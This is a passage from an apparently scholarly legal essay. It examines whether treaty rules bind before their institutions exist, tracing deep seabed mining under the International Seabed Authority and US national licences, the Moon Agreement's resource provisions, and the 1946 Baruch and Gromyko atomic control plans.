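None of these seven had a treaty in force behind it. The scheme rested on the consent of the states that took part, and an exclusive right from the Commission bound only governments that accepted the Commission. But the scheme let exploration proceed under common rules for seven years before the Authority existed. Body-first and rule-first lawyers tend to overlook the fact that duties that need an administrator can have a temporary one.

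### Two sets of licences for one ocean floor

The United States, West Germany and the United Kingdom stayed out and relied on the national mining laws they had passed from 1980 onwards. In September 1982 these three and France agreed on a procedure for resolving overlapping claims. In August 1984 the four countries, along with Belgium, Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, signed a Provisional Understanding that none of them would license a site another had already licensed. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which administers the American law, issued four exploration licences that year. Alberts and Alegría report in *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size* that the holders gave up two of them in the 1990s and that Lockheed Martin still has the other two.

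The Preparatory Commission answered in August 1985 with a declaration that the convention and its resolutions were the only regime for the Area, and that incompatible claims made outside it would not be recognized. In practice, the two systems were less hostile than the declaration suggested, and France and Japan belonged to both. When the Soviet application overlapped with sites that Western consortia wanted, the governments concerned settled the boundaries in August 1987, and the United States joined the settlement through an exchange of notes. Both sides respected the agreed boundaries even though they still rejected each other's legal theories.

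### Law or nickel?

Companies surveyed and sampled large areas of seabed in these years, but the only mining was experimental. Consortia had lifted several hundred tonnes of nodules in trials in the late 1970s. In 2022 The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, reported raising about 3,000 tonnes in another trial, this time under an Authority contract.

The American licensees are the best test of whether the law held everyone back, because their government denied that the ban on mining existed. The US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 allowed commercial mining with a permit from January 1988, but nobody applied for one for thirty-seven years. Metal prices were weak for much of the 1980s and 1990s, mines on land could supply nickel and copper more cheaply, and lifting nodules through four or five kilometres of water was unproven at scale. These reasons explain the restraint during the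 first gap better than the common heritage principle does.

Law mattered too, though more as a problem for financiers than as a prohibition. Lockheed's British subsidiary obtained two exploration contracts from the Authority, in 2013 and 2016, although its parent already held American licences in the same ocean. A company wouldn't do that if it thought its existing title would satisfy a lender. In July 2026, the chair of the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission told member states that many contractors were spending far less than they had projected. *Summary of the Thirty-first Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (Tsioumanis, Davenport and Ovalle, 2026) records that the contractors blamed the lack of mining rules. That explanation reflects better on them than a poor deposit or a lack of money would, so they had a motive to give it, but it is consistent with what Lockheed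 did.

### The repair of 1994

The convention entered into force on 16 November 1994, a year after the sixtieth country ratified it. Nearly all sixty were developing countries. Nandan and colleagues write that the original mining chapter, Part XI, had kept the industrialised states out for more than a decade. Under Part XI's original terms, the Authority would have started without most of the countries able to fund it or mine under its rules.

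Consultations that began in 1990 produced the 1994 Agreement on implementing Part XI, which in effect rewrote that part. The Agreement dropped the compulsory transfer of mining technology and the subsidies for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining arm. It also changed voting in the Council, the Authority's 36-member executive organ, so that each group of states could protect its interests, and it limited the institutions' growth to what their work required. The Agreement prevails where it conflicts with Part XI.

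The UN General Assembly adopted the Agreement on 28 July 1994, less than four months before the unrevised convention took effect. Forty states had to consent before the Agreement could enter into force, which clearly would not happen by November. Article 7 therefore applied the Agreement provisionally from 16 November. This covered states that signed it. It also covered states that had voted for it in the Assembly, without further action on their part, unless they opted out.

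Provisional application brought in the United States, the main opponent of the original scheme. It signed the Agreement in July 1994 and was a provisional member of the Authority for four years without ratifying. After the Agreement entered into force in July 1996, states applying it provisionally could remain provisional members until November 1998 at the latest. The Senate never voted on the treaty, so American membership lapsed on 16 November 1998.

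The Authority was barely operational at first. It had no secretary-general until March 1996 and no exploration rules until July 2000, and it issued its first contracts in 2001. Throughout this time, article 137 of the convention banned the parties from mining outside the scheme. The Agreement let the seven pioneer investors turn their registrations into exploration contracts, and all of them did. Anyone else who wanted to explore was subject to the prohibition and, for several years, had no practical way to get permission. Nobody seems to have argued that this made the prohibition void.

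### What was still missing in late 2026

By 2026 the Authority had 172 members, including the European Union. It had issued 31 exploration contracts to 21 contractors, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Nations Meeting in Jamaica Urged to Maintain Deep-Sea Mining Moratorium* (2026). Tsioumanis and colleagues cite the annual report as giving "21 contracts", but that seems to be the number of contractors. Other parts of the regime had mostly not been put into practice.

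| Part of the regime | State of it in the second half of 2026 | What fills the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration rules | Complete: nodules (2000), sulphides (2010), cobalt-rich crusts (2012) | No gap |
| Exploitation rules | Third revision of a draft; talks continue in 2027 | The convention and the 1994 Agreement |
| The Enterprise | An interim director-general and a budget of $794,500 for 2027–28 | Mostly the secretariat |
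| Economic Planning Commission, meant to help countries that mine the same metals on land | Not yet functioning | The Legal and Technical Commission |
| Sharing of benefits | Members still comparing direct payments with a common fund | Nothing, and there are no proceeds to share |

Several unresolved issues are holding up the exploitation rules. In March 2026 the Council left benefit sharing, liability and environmental compensation unsettled, according to A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining In 2026* (2026). In July it was still debating whether inspectors may examine a contractor's machinery if that interferes with production, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 13 July 2026* (2026). The annual session ended without agreement on the rules, as blue News' *Deep-sea mining* (2026) reported on 1 August. The Council asked the secretariat for a draft roadmap by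 the end of October and scheduled its next meetings for March and July 2027.

The Enterprise has a different difficulty, which the drafters created deliberately. Under the 1994 Agreement, the Council considers making it independent only after approving another operator's mining plan or receiving an application for a joint venture with the Enterprise. The Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) lists both the Enterprise and the Economic Planning Commission as "still in development", thirty-two years after the convention took effect. The delay avoided the absurd expense of running an independent mining company with nothing to mine. But the Enterprise was supposed to be the developing countries' way into the industry, and it has to wait for a competitor or a joint-venture partner before it can be considered for independence.

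### The two-year rule

Some negotiators in 1994 foresaw that members might never finish the mining rules. Their safeguard is section 1, paragraph 15 of the Agreement's annex, which needs careful reading because people often describe it as a right to mine after two years.

1. The Council may write exploitation rules whenever it thinks the Authority needs them. A member state can also force the pace. It does so by making a request on the ground that one of its nationals intends to apply for approval of a *plan of work for exploitation*, the plan on which a mining contract rests.
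2. From that request, the Council has two years to complete the adoption of the rules.
3. If the two years run out, nothing follows automatically. The next step applies only if the rules are late and somebody's application is pending.
4. In that case the Council "shall none the less consider and provisionally approve" the plan. It works from the convention, any rules it has adopted provisionally, the principles in the annex and a ban on discriminating between contractors.

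The fourth step is disputed. Read literally, "shall" governs both verbs, so the Council must approve the plan as well as consider it. The opposing argument is that considering a plan would be pointless if the Council had to approve it anyway, and that the Council can't set aside its duty under article 145 of the convention to protect the marine environment. This argument seems stronger to the extent that a plan fails the convention's own tests, since the paragraph requires the Council to judge the plan by the convention. It is less persuasive as a ground for refusing every plan merely because the detailed rules are late, since the paragraph addresses exactly that situation. The text also doesn't settle whether a *provisional* approval is enough for a contractor to start digging.

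If the Legal and Technical Commission recommends a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its voting chambers. If the Commission does not recommend the plan, supporters have to win a Council vote to approve it.

Nauru (spelled Naoero in the Authority's 2026 debates) made the only request so far, on 25 June 2021. It sponsors Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a subsidiary of The Metals Company. In March 2023 the Council declared that commercial exploitation should not take place without rules. It missed the deadline of 9 July 2023, and later that month set a new target of 2025, which it also missed.

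NORI did not apply in July 2023, and Alberts and Alegría confirm that the Authority had still received no mining application in 2026. The third step was therefore never satisfied, and the Council has never had to choose between the two readings. Nobody knows what would have happened if NORI had applied. The Metals Company had announced plans to apply in June 2025, but by then it had turned to the US government.

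Nauru's delegates complained in July 2026 that the process had outlasted its purpose. Greece said that writing the rules "is not a race against time", and by the end of the session 46 countries supported a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Nauru replied that such a pause has no basis in the convention. The convention indeed contains no explicit moratorium, but article 137 already prevents mining without a contract, so states that want a pause can largely get one by not agreeing on the terms of a contract. The two-year rule was supposed to counter that tactic, but it has proved weak.

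### How the duties reach a mining company

A mining company needs both a sponsoring state and a contract with the Authority, so the Authority can enforce the company's duties under the contract and the state can enforce them under national law.

Nauru wanted to know what sponsorship might cost. In 2010 it told the Authority that it couldn't afford the liability if something went badly wrong at sea, and the Council put the question to the law of the sea tribunal's Seabed Disputes Chamber. Besides the due-diligence standard, the Chamber's advisory opinion of 1 February 2011 made several points that bear on an unfinished regime:

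- A sponsor also has duties of its own, whatever the company does. They include assisting the Authority, applying a precautionary approach and making sure that the contractor carries out an environmental impact assessment.
- A private contract between the state and the company isn't enough. The state needs laws, regulations and some means of enforcing them.
- Poor states owe the same standard of care as rich ones. Otherwise companies would shop for "sponsoring States of convenience", as shipowners do for flags.
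- The sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure caused damage. If the state did everything required and the company can't pay, the damage may go uncompensated.

The Chamber took these duties from the convention, the exploration rules and general international law. It did not wait for the exploitation rules, and the duties apply today. States could follow them without a finished institution. The Chamber also found a gap in liability and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund, which could not pay anyone until it was set up. Fifteen years later, members are still arguing about environmental compensation.

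Since 2025, the contract system has faced its first serious test. The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission opened an inquiry into whether NORI and a sister company, Tonga Offshore Mining Limited, were breaking their contracts. A&O Shearman attributes the inquiry largely to an attempt by the companies' parent, The Metals Company, to mine under American law instead. The two companies then sued the Authority before the Chamber over the inquiry's procedure. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber ordered the Authority to respect due process and to explain its questions well enough for the companies to answer them. It also told all sides not to aggravate the dispute.

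Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract. Many members insisted that the extension implied nothing about the inquiry. Greenpeace disagreed, saying that a failure to impose consequences looks like permission. It pointed out that data NORI collected under its contract with the Authority had informed its sister company's American application. The Deep Sea Conservation Coalition argued that a body unable to control explorers is not ready to control miners. That is a fair worry about competence, but the dispute suggests that rules can bind before the regime is complete, since NORI is asking for fair treatment under its contract and the Chamber could issue orders to both sides.

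### Washington's own licences

On 27 March 2025, the day before a Council meeting ended, delegates learned that a new American subsidiary, TMC USA, planned to apply for mining rights under the 1980 Act. On 24 April, President Trump signed an executive order telling NOAA to process such applications faster, and TMC USA applied within days.

Congress had written the Act as a temporary measure pending a future treaty. Because the United States never ratified one, the Act became the permanent American regime. On 21 January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit together. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that TMC USA filed the first combined application the next day and increased its proposed mining area from about 25,000 to 65,000 square kilometres.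 Parts of that area overlap with areas covered by the contracts that TMC USA's sister companies hold with the Authority.

Alberts and Alegría count at least seven other companies that followed and about a dozen applications since April 2025, nine of which appear to be still active. In the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, the Pacific nodule field between Hawaii and Mexico, American licences and applications cover about half as much seabed as the Authority's contracts. *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (Schuler, 2026) reports that one applicant, Deep Sea Minerals Corp., said in June that NOAA had found it in "substantial compliance".

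These announcements are easy to misread because an American application passes through several stages before anyone may mine. NOAA first checks that the application is complete. It then *certifies* the applicant, meaning it accepts the company's finances, technology and plans. It can issue the licence or permit only after an environmental review. By 30 September 2026, NOAA had certified one TMC USA application, for exploration alone. Two conservation groups sued that day because NOAA had not published the supporting documents. In the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026), one of the plaintiffs called the certification the first since Trump took office.

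The combined application is further behind. On 9 November, Marine Technology News carried a Reuters report, *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026), that a decision was due by mid-December. That decision concerns certification, not the permit itself, and the environmental review is still to follow, according to PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026), an article in favour of the project. NOAA found the application compliant in May according to Legal 500, or in August according to PJ Media. *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a pro-mining blog post by van Dyke, reports that a senior NOAA official promised a first commercial permit within twelve months. As of mid-November 2026, there was no report that NOAA had issued any new licence or permit.

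The Authority's secretary-general, Leticia Carvalho, said in March 2025 that any unilateral mining "would constitute a violation of international law". At the July 2026 session, members reaffirmed the Authority's exclusive mandate, and the African Group, Russia, China and others objected that American applications overlap with about 80,000 square kilometres reserved for the Enterprise, the Authority's mining arm. The reservation system goes back to the pioneer investors, who had to give up half of what they found. The Enterprise, which has less than a million dollars and no ships, now has a large stake in whether others respect its reserved areas.

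Members also discussed asking the Seabed Disputes Chamber what mining by non-parties would mean legally for the Authority. *ISA moves to challenge US, curb mining race*, a commentary in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, had urged this as a way to act before Washington approved anything. The session seems to have ended without a request. WWF complained afterwards that the meeting had produced only one significant decision apart from the budget, about mining companies attending as observers.

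### Does the common heritage bind a state outside the convention?

The American position has changed little since the disputes of the 1970s. In July 2026 the US delegation told the Assembly that Part XI is "contractual in character", so it binds only its parties, and mining remains a freedom of the high seas for everyone else. NOAA explains its powers the same way.

Carvalho, France and many other governments answer that the rule now covers everyone. They have a better case than the Group of 77 had in 1979, when the evidence was a declaration that its own supporters had qualified with reservations. The treaty now has 171 states and the European Union as parties, including Britain, Germany, France and Japan, and its institution has a quarter-century of contracts. The United States also supported the regime at times. It signed the 1994 Agreement and applied it provisionally for four years,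 and several presidents asked the Senate to approve the convention.

Treaty membership is awkward evidence of customary law, however. The American lawyer Richard Baxter pointed out that as more states join a treaty, fewer remain outside it whose behaviour could show what the law requires without it. A party that refrains from unlicensed mining may just be keeping its treaty promise. The statements made in 2025 and 2026 help a little, because governments were speaking about what a *non-party* may do. But they don't overcome the persistent objector rule, which exempts a state that has consistently objected to a custom since it was forming. The United States has objected since 1969 and has kept two licences in force since 1984. The presidents who sought ratification are unlikely to have thought that the mining rules already bound the country, and the 1994 renegotiation would make little sense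 if those rules had already bound the industrial states.

Supporters of a universal rule could answer the objection in two ways. They could call the common heritage a peremptory norm, but article 311(6), the compromise that followed Chile's attempt to have it declared one, applies only to the parties. A narrower argument is that the United States signed the 1994 Agreement, and so took on a signatory's duty not to defeat that treaty's object and purpose. Licensing a rival mining industry in the areas reserved for the Enterprise would plausibly breach that duty. Opponents could reply that the duty has ended, because thirty-two years without ratification, followed by an official programme of unilateral licensing, make it clear enough that the United States won't join. No court has ruled on either argument.

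The duty to mine only through the Authority probably does not bind the United States, though this is less settled than it was in 1982. The older rule against claiming the seabed does bind it, and the US government hardly contests this. The 1980 Act disclaims any sovereignty or ownership over the deep seabed, and a licence under it excludes only other Americans and citizens of states with a reciprocal arrangement. Even on the American theory, NOAA must show reasonable regard for other states, and it would struggle to do so if it licensed a site that another country's contractor had been exploring for twenty years.

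The convention may affect an American permit more through the other countries involved than directly. Article 137 forbids parties to recognise rights to minerals that anyone has taken outside the scheme. The Metals Company is incorporated in Canada, which is a party, and article 139 makes Canada responsible for companies of its nationality. The company is also looking at existing processing plants overseas, according to PJ Media. If those plants are in a country that has ratified the convention, its government will have to decide whether it can admit nodules that the seller has no right to own under the convention.

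## Does the Moon Agreement forbid mining until a regime is set up?

The International Seabed Authority was late and incomplete, but the Moon has no equivalent body at all. The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), in force since July 1984, declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. It also commits its parties to setting up an international regime for exploiting those resources, which they have never done. The text and the drafting record suggest that the parties may allow mining before the regime exists, though some lawyers conclude that they may not. The Agreement already imposes other duties on its parties in the meantime.

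### What Article 11 requires now

Article 11 covers resources on the Moon and, through article 1, on asteroids and other bodies in the solar system. Its paragraphs take effect at different times.

| Paragraph | Content | Does it wait for the regime? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The Moon and its resources are common heritage, which "finds its expression" in the Agreement, particularly paragraph 5 | It sets a legal status; the duties are in other paragraphs |
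| 2 and 3 | No state may claim the Moon, and nobody may own its surface, its subsurface or resources "in place" | No |
| 5 | Parties undertake to establish a regime when exploitation "is about to become feasible" | This is the duty to create it |
| 6 | Parties report resources they find to the UN Secretary-General, the public and scientists, as far as feasible | No |
| 7 | The regime's main purposes: orderly and safe development, rational management, wider opportunities, equitable sharing | Yes, taken alone |
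| 8 | All resource activities must be compatible with those purposes and with the rules on scientific samples | No, though sharing is hard to apply without a regime |

The odd phrase in paragraph 1 was a compromise. Argentina proposed the common heritage principle for the Moon in 1970, and the Soviet Union resisted it for years, partly because it feared an international organisation that would manage or even own space resources. Marques de Azevedo (2024) recounts in *Regulating Space Resource Activities in a Fair and Equitable Manner* that the Soviet Union accepted the principle once Austrian and Brazilian drafts tied its meaning to the Agreement's own provisions. A lawyer therefore can't read the seabed rules into the word "heritage" and has to find any ban on mining in the Agreement itself.

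Paragraph 5 is already a binding promise, but the parties don't have to set up the regime until exploitation is about to become feasible, and the Agreement doesn't say who decides when that is. Because no state can set up the regime alone, each party's duty at that point is, in practice, to try in good faith to negotiate one with the others.

Under Article 18, a third of the parties can ask the Secretary-General for a review conference if a majority agrees, and the conference must consider the regime. With 17 parties, six could ask and nine would have to agree. *Reviewing the Moon Agreement or Amending the Outer Space Treaty* (Marboe, 2019) suggests that so small a group might be tempted to write the rules itself. As of *Governance of Space Resources Activities* (Osada, 2022), the parties had never held a review conference.

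Paragraph 8 deserves more attention because it already applies to mining. A party whose company sold lunar ice and kept all the proceeds would struggle to show that this was compatible with equitable sharing. How much it would have to share, and with whom, is unclear. The duty to benefit mankind in the 1970 seabed Declaration raises the same difficulty.

The parties can also check on one another without an agency. Article 14 requires them to ensure that companies under their jurisdiction act on the Moon only with a state's authority and continuing supervision. Article 15 requires each party to open its stations and vehicles there to visits from other parties that give reasonable notice, and the Secretary-General can help with disputes.

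### The argument that mining must wait

The argument that mining must wait rests largely on the timing in paragraph 5. The parties promised to set up a regime "to govern the exploitation" just before exploitation becomes feasible. If companies could start mining first, the regime might come too late to govern them.

Two other provisions give this reading some support. Paragraph 4 grants a right to "exploration and use", but paragraph 5 refers to "exploitation", so the drafters may have meant different things by the two terms. Article 6(2) lets parties collect samples and use minerals to support their missions, but only in the course of scientific investigation. Such a narrow permission would be odd if parties could already mine freely.

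Marques de Azevedo writes that a common heritage regime requires collective management and does not permit unilateral exploitation. Taken alone, this principle would rule out mining under a national licence. But he also rejects a moratorium, and the two views are consistent only if the principle applies once the regime is set up, and not in the years before.

American opponents of the treaty also found a moratorium in it, for the opposite reason. Leigh Ratiner, a lawyer for the L-5 Society, which campaigned for space settlement, told a Senate hearing in 1980 that article 11 implied a moratorium and would deter investment. Dula warned that the treaty would "chill and hinder" commercial exploitation. Both wanted the United States to stay out, so the strictest reading of the text suited them.

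### What the text and the drafting record support

Under article 31 of the Vienna Convention, interpreters start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also take into account later practice that establishes the parties' agreement on what the treaty means. Article 32 lets them use the drafting record to confirm the result or resolve an ambiguity.

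No sentence in the Agreement prohibits exploitation. The drafters could have written one, since the General Assembly had adopted an explicit seabed moratorium in 1969. Paragraph 3 bars ownership only of resources "in place". Neil Hosenball, who led the American delegation, told the Senate that the United States had used those words in a 1973 working paper so that the ban would not cover extracted minerals.

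Marques de Azevedo also argues from the phrase "about to become feasible". He says some exploitation must come before a regime is set up, or nobody could tell that it was about to become feasible. This proves less than he claims, because trials could show the same thing. In explaining why it welcomed the text in 1979, the American delegation spoke of "experimental beginnings" and then "pilot operations", and a commercial mine goes well beyond either. The wording therefore leaves some doubt, and Marboe's 2016 paper *The End of the Concept of "Common Heritage of Mankind"?* calls the moratorium question "not entirely clear".

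The drafting record, as set out by Osada, removes most of that doubt. In 1973 India proposed that nobody exploit the Moon's resources except under the future regime, and Iran took a similar view the next year. The 1975 draft included a moratorium clause in square brackets, which usually meant that delegates had not agreed on it. In 1976 Mexico argued that the draft could already be read as imposing a moratorium, while Italy suggested that states could use resources on the Moon but bring them to Earth only under the regime. Austria's 1978 draft left the clause out. At the committee's final meeting on the text, in July 1979, the United States said that the draft "places no moratorium upon the exploitation" of resources before a regime exists, and the committee approved the draft by consensus.

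A deleted clause shows only that its supporters failed to get it, and one delegation can't speak for the rest. But the states that wanted a ban had explicitly asked for one and then joined the consensus without it. In *The Appropriateness of the Moon Agreement for Lunar Exploration and Use*, Jakhu, Hobe and Freeland (2010) also conclude that the negotiators understood there would be no moratorium. In *Commercial Space Activities*, written when the treaty was new, Menter had already reached the same view from the negotiating history.

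A later statement by some of the parties fits this reading. In 2008, seven of the thirteen parties at the time jointly stated that international law does not prohibit exploitation, though exploitation must respect the ban on national appropriation and other principles of space law. Mexico joined the statement despite its position in 1976. The other six parties did not join, so the statement is not an agreement among all the parties, but it is good evidence of how the treaty's most active supporters understood the treaty.

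A party can therefore probably let a company mine before the regime exists, but it would have to supervise the company, claim no title to the ground, report what the company finds and keep the work compatible with the purposes in paragraph 7. A party that licensed a commercial mine but refused to discuss a regime would not seem to be honouring paragraph 5.

### Seventeen parties, and who is missing

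The Agreement needed only five ratifications to enter into force, and they came from the Philippines, Uruguay, Chile, the Netherlands and Austria, none of which could reach the Moon on its own. The United Nations treaty register listed 17 parties in January 2025. Saudi Arabia, which had joined in 2012, gave notice in January 2023 that it would withdraw and left a year later. The United States, Russia, China and Japan have never signed. France and India signed in the early 1980s but have not ratified, so at most they must avoid defeating the treaty's purpose.

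Explanations differ for why so few states joined the agreement. Jakhu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lack of lunar missions, since states saw no need for rules about something nobody was doing. Osada gives more weight to article 11, which industrial states associated with their bitter experience in the seabed talks. The State Department defended the treaty at the 1980 hearing and denied that it contained a legal moratorium. An account of the hearing from the National Space Society, which is hostile to the treaty, says lobbying by the L-5 Society delayed the government's decision on whether to sign.

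The powers that have not joined the Moon Agreement do belong to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which has more than 110 parties. That treaty bans national appropriation of celestial bodies and guarantees every state the freedom to explore and use them. It does not require a formal management body, as Christol (1998) noted in comparing the two treaties. The legal dispute for an American or Chinese company is therefore over whether taking minerals amounts to appropriating the place they came from, and has little to do with whether mining must wait for a regime.

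### What states did instead

In November 2015 the US Congress gave American citizens the right to own, transport, use and sell space resources they have obtained, subject to the country's international obligations. An earlier version of the bill would also have brought resources still in the ground under American law. Joanne Gabrynowicz, a space lawyer whom congressional staff consulted, warned that this would be a form of national appropriation. The final Act refers to resources "obtained" and disclaims sovereignty over any celestial body.

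Luxembourg's 2017 law states more bluntly that space resources can be appropriated, and it requires companies to get written authorisation for each mission. The government justified the law by drawing on an 1810 mining law that separated a mine from the land above it, and on a nineteenth-century jurist's comparison with fish and wild animals. The country's Council of State, which reviews draft laws, advised deleting the article on appropriation because international law had not settled the question, but parliament kept it. The United Arab Emirates passed a space resource law in 2019, and Japan passed one in 2021.

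In April 2020 President Trump ordered the secretary of state to object whenever another country or organisation treated the Moon Agreement as customary law. That October, the United States and seven other countries signed the Artemis Accords, a set of political commitments on exploring the Moon and beyond. The signatories affirm that extracting space resources is not inherently national appropriation. The United States negotiated the Accords country by country because it considered the UN's space committee too slow. More than fifty countries had signed by the end of 2024.

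### How the parties reacted

The first test came at the UN space committee's legal subcommittee in April 2016, five months after the American law. Thirteen of the Agreement's sixteen parties attended, and Marboe found that most said nothing about mining. She suggests they either saw no urgency or didn't want to annoy possible partners.

Belgium spoke most forcefully. It doubted that anyone could separate a ban on appropriating a celestial body from a ban on appropriating its resources, and said that a national law could not provide legal certainty by itself. Mexico rejected a first-come, first-served approach. Neither country demanded a halt to mining until a regime existed, and Belgium was willing to accept a new instrument open to all states instead of one under the Agreement. The United States answered that its law breached nothing until the government authorised an actual extraction,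 and that it would review any application against its treaty obligations.

Belgium went further three years later, this time with Greece, which is not a party. The two governments called an international framework a *sine qua non* (an indispensable condition) for "efficient, lawful and sustainable exploitation" in *Proposal for the establishment of a working group* (UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 2019). They also said that developments at the time might already have triggered the duty in paragraph 5. If so, the parties should by now be negotiating a regime, with or without the main space powers.

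In 2021 the subcommittee agreed to a more modest step, creating a working group on space resources with a plan that runs to 2027. The group is to recommend principles that the General Assembly might then adopt, so in 2026 the UN was still some way from even a non-binding text.

At least nine of the Moon Agreement's seventeen parties had signed the Artemis Accords by the end of 2024. Australia was among the first eight signatories, Mexico signed in 2021, and the Netherlands, Belgium, Uruguay, Peru, Armenia, Chile and Austria followed. Saudi Arabia signed in July 2022, six months before it gave notice that it was leaving the Agreement. Joining both is not a breach if article 11 contains no moratorium, and having signed the Accords makes it harder for these governments to argue that it does. But the Accords do not release them from paragraph 5 of that article, and Osada notes that Australia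 and Mexico may have to explain how the two texts fit together.

Nobody has yet mined the Moon or an asteroid commercially, so the parties could still agree on a regime before mining starts, but they can't impose it on anyone else. If a company with an American or Luxembourg licence starts mining before they agree, they will have to accommodate ownership that other governments already recognise. Belgium warned in 2016 that a precedent drawn from national claims could fix states' advantages and disadvantages "virtually irrevocably".

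## Which came first in other treaties, the rule or the institution?

States had already voted for the common heritage principle when lawyers began to argue over whether it needed an institution. With atomic weapons, governments argued at the start about whether the rule or the institution should come first, and the 1946 talks broke down partly over that question. Later treaties have used almost every possible order. Several bound states for years without a working institution of their own. How states behaved in those years depended a good deal on how much they wanted to break the rules and whether others could see them do it.

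### The American plan: control before disarmament

In January 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission and asked its twelve members for proposals to confine atomic energy to peaceful uses, remove atomic weapons from national armaments and protect states that complied from states that cheated.

The American plan began as a report that consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department that March. They thought inspection alone would fail. Under their proposal, a new international authority would own the world's uranium, run every dangerous plant itself and license the harmless ones (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The United States would keep its own programme going until the authority existed. According to Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal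 Report*, some steps had to come in a fixed order for the plan to work at all, while governments could negotiate the order of others.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had made his delegate, toughened the plan and presented it on 14 June. His speech, Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), implies this sequence:

1. States agree on a charter that fixes the authority's powers and provides for the stages by which it takes over.
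2. Once they have ratified it, the United States releases more of what it knows, and more again when the authority exists.
3. The authority sets itself up. One of its earliest tasks is to survey the world's uranium and thorium.
4. When the whole system is in "effective operation", with punishments for violators, states stop making bombs and dispose of those they have.

Baruch argued that states had tried renouncing weapons without guarantees before, and that nobody would trust the method again. He also argued that a government that seized an atomic plant might have a bomb within twelve months, so detection and punishment had to be ready in advance, and no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment.

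He argued that if countries may run their own atomic plants, an inspector who finds one has to guess at its purpose, because the early stages of production are much the same for a power station and a bomb. If only the authority may run such plants, any other plant is a violation, whatever its purpose. The institution's monopoly would therefore make breaches of the rule recognisable, in addition to helping catch them.

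This position put the body first, but only for one duty. Baruch refused to accept a ban on atomic weapons without an authority, but he did not claim that such a ban could have no legal force. The proposals he submitted in December, which Gromyko forwarded to Moscow in *Telegram, Gromyko to Cde. Dekanozov* (1946), put the ban and the authority in a single treaty. It would take effect only after the states whose participation mattered had ratified it, and stages would follow.

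### The Soviet answer: prohibition first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a draft convention. Its parties would promise never to use atomic weapons, to forbid their production and storage, and to destroy all stocks within three months of the convention taking effect. Within six months they would pass laws with severe penalties for anyone who broke it. Two committees would then work on sharing scientific information and making sure that states complied. Both would be under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

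Gromyko gave his fullest defence of putting the ban before inspection two years later, in the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948). He said states had to decide what to control before they could control it, so an inspectorate without a prohibition would have nothing to enforce. When his opponents objected that some country might break the ban, he answered that the same is true of every treaty, yet governments still sign them. He said inspection could and should supplement the ban afterwards. He had also claimed to be the practical one in July 1946, when, according to Papers Past's *Soviet's Proposal*, he said that rival schemes looked radical but could not achieve the world's goal.

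The first argument is right, but it only shows that states must *agree* on the prohibition before they set up an inspectorate. They could still bring the two into effect on the same day. The second argument holds for treaties in general but is weak for this one. Cheating on a fishing quota leaves the other states with fewer fish, but if a state hid a few bombs after everyone else had destroyed theirs, the others might have no remedy.

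The American ambassador in Moscow, Smith (1946), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State*, called the proposal thoroughly disingenuous because it obscured the real issue, inspection. Some Soviet officials saw the same weakness. According to the historian David Holloway in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the physicist Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn warned in October that his government seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 9 November Stalin approved a new Soviet point calling for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. By the winter both governments said they wanted a ban and inspectors, but they still disagreed about which should come first and about the veto.

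### Who would carry the risk in between?

The Soviet Union and the United States each proposed an order of steps that protected itself until international control was working. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would give up its bombs within three months, before anyone could check what was happening inside the Soviet Union. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium at the start, while the United States kept making bombs until the last stage.

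Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the Soviet case better than Gromyko did. He said Moscow's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its science and of its ore, and Baruch wanted the Soviets to reveal both before the United States decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could collect the information and then abandon the process without losing much. *Pravda* asked why the Americans should keep producing bombs throughout the process. Soviet leaders also feared that a map of their plants would be used to choose targets.

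Stages were supposed to spread this risk, but they could not spread it evenly because one side had weapons to give up and the other had secrets. If the deal collapsed, a country that had handed over some of its bombs could build more, but a country that had revealed its secrets could not take them back.

### The vote and the collapse

Ten members of the Commission approved a report based on the American proposals on 30 December 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. (Zaidi and Dafoe place the vote in the Security Council, which received the report afterwards.) The report included Baruch's demand that no state could veto a punishment, as Kihss (1946) reported in the *New York Herald Tribune* under the headline *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*. A cable home from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), lists Gromyko's objections that day, including that a decision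 on prohibition should come first.

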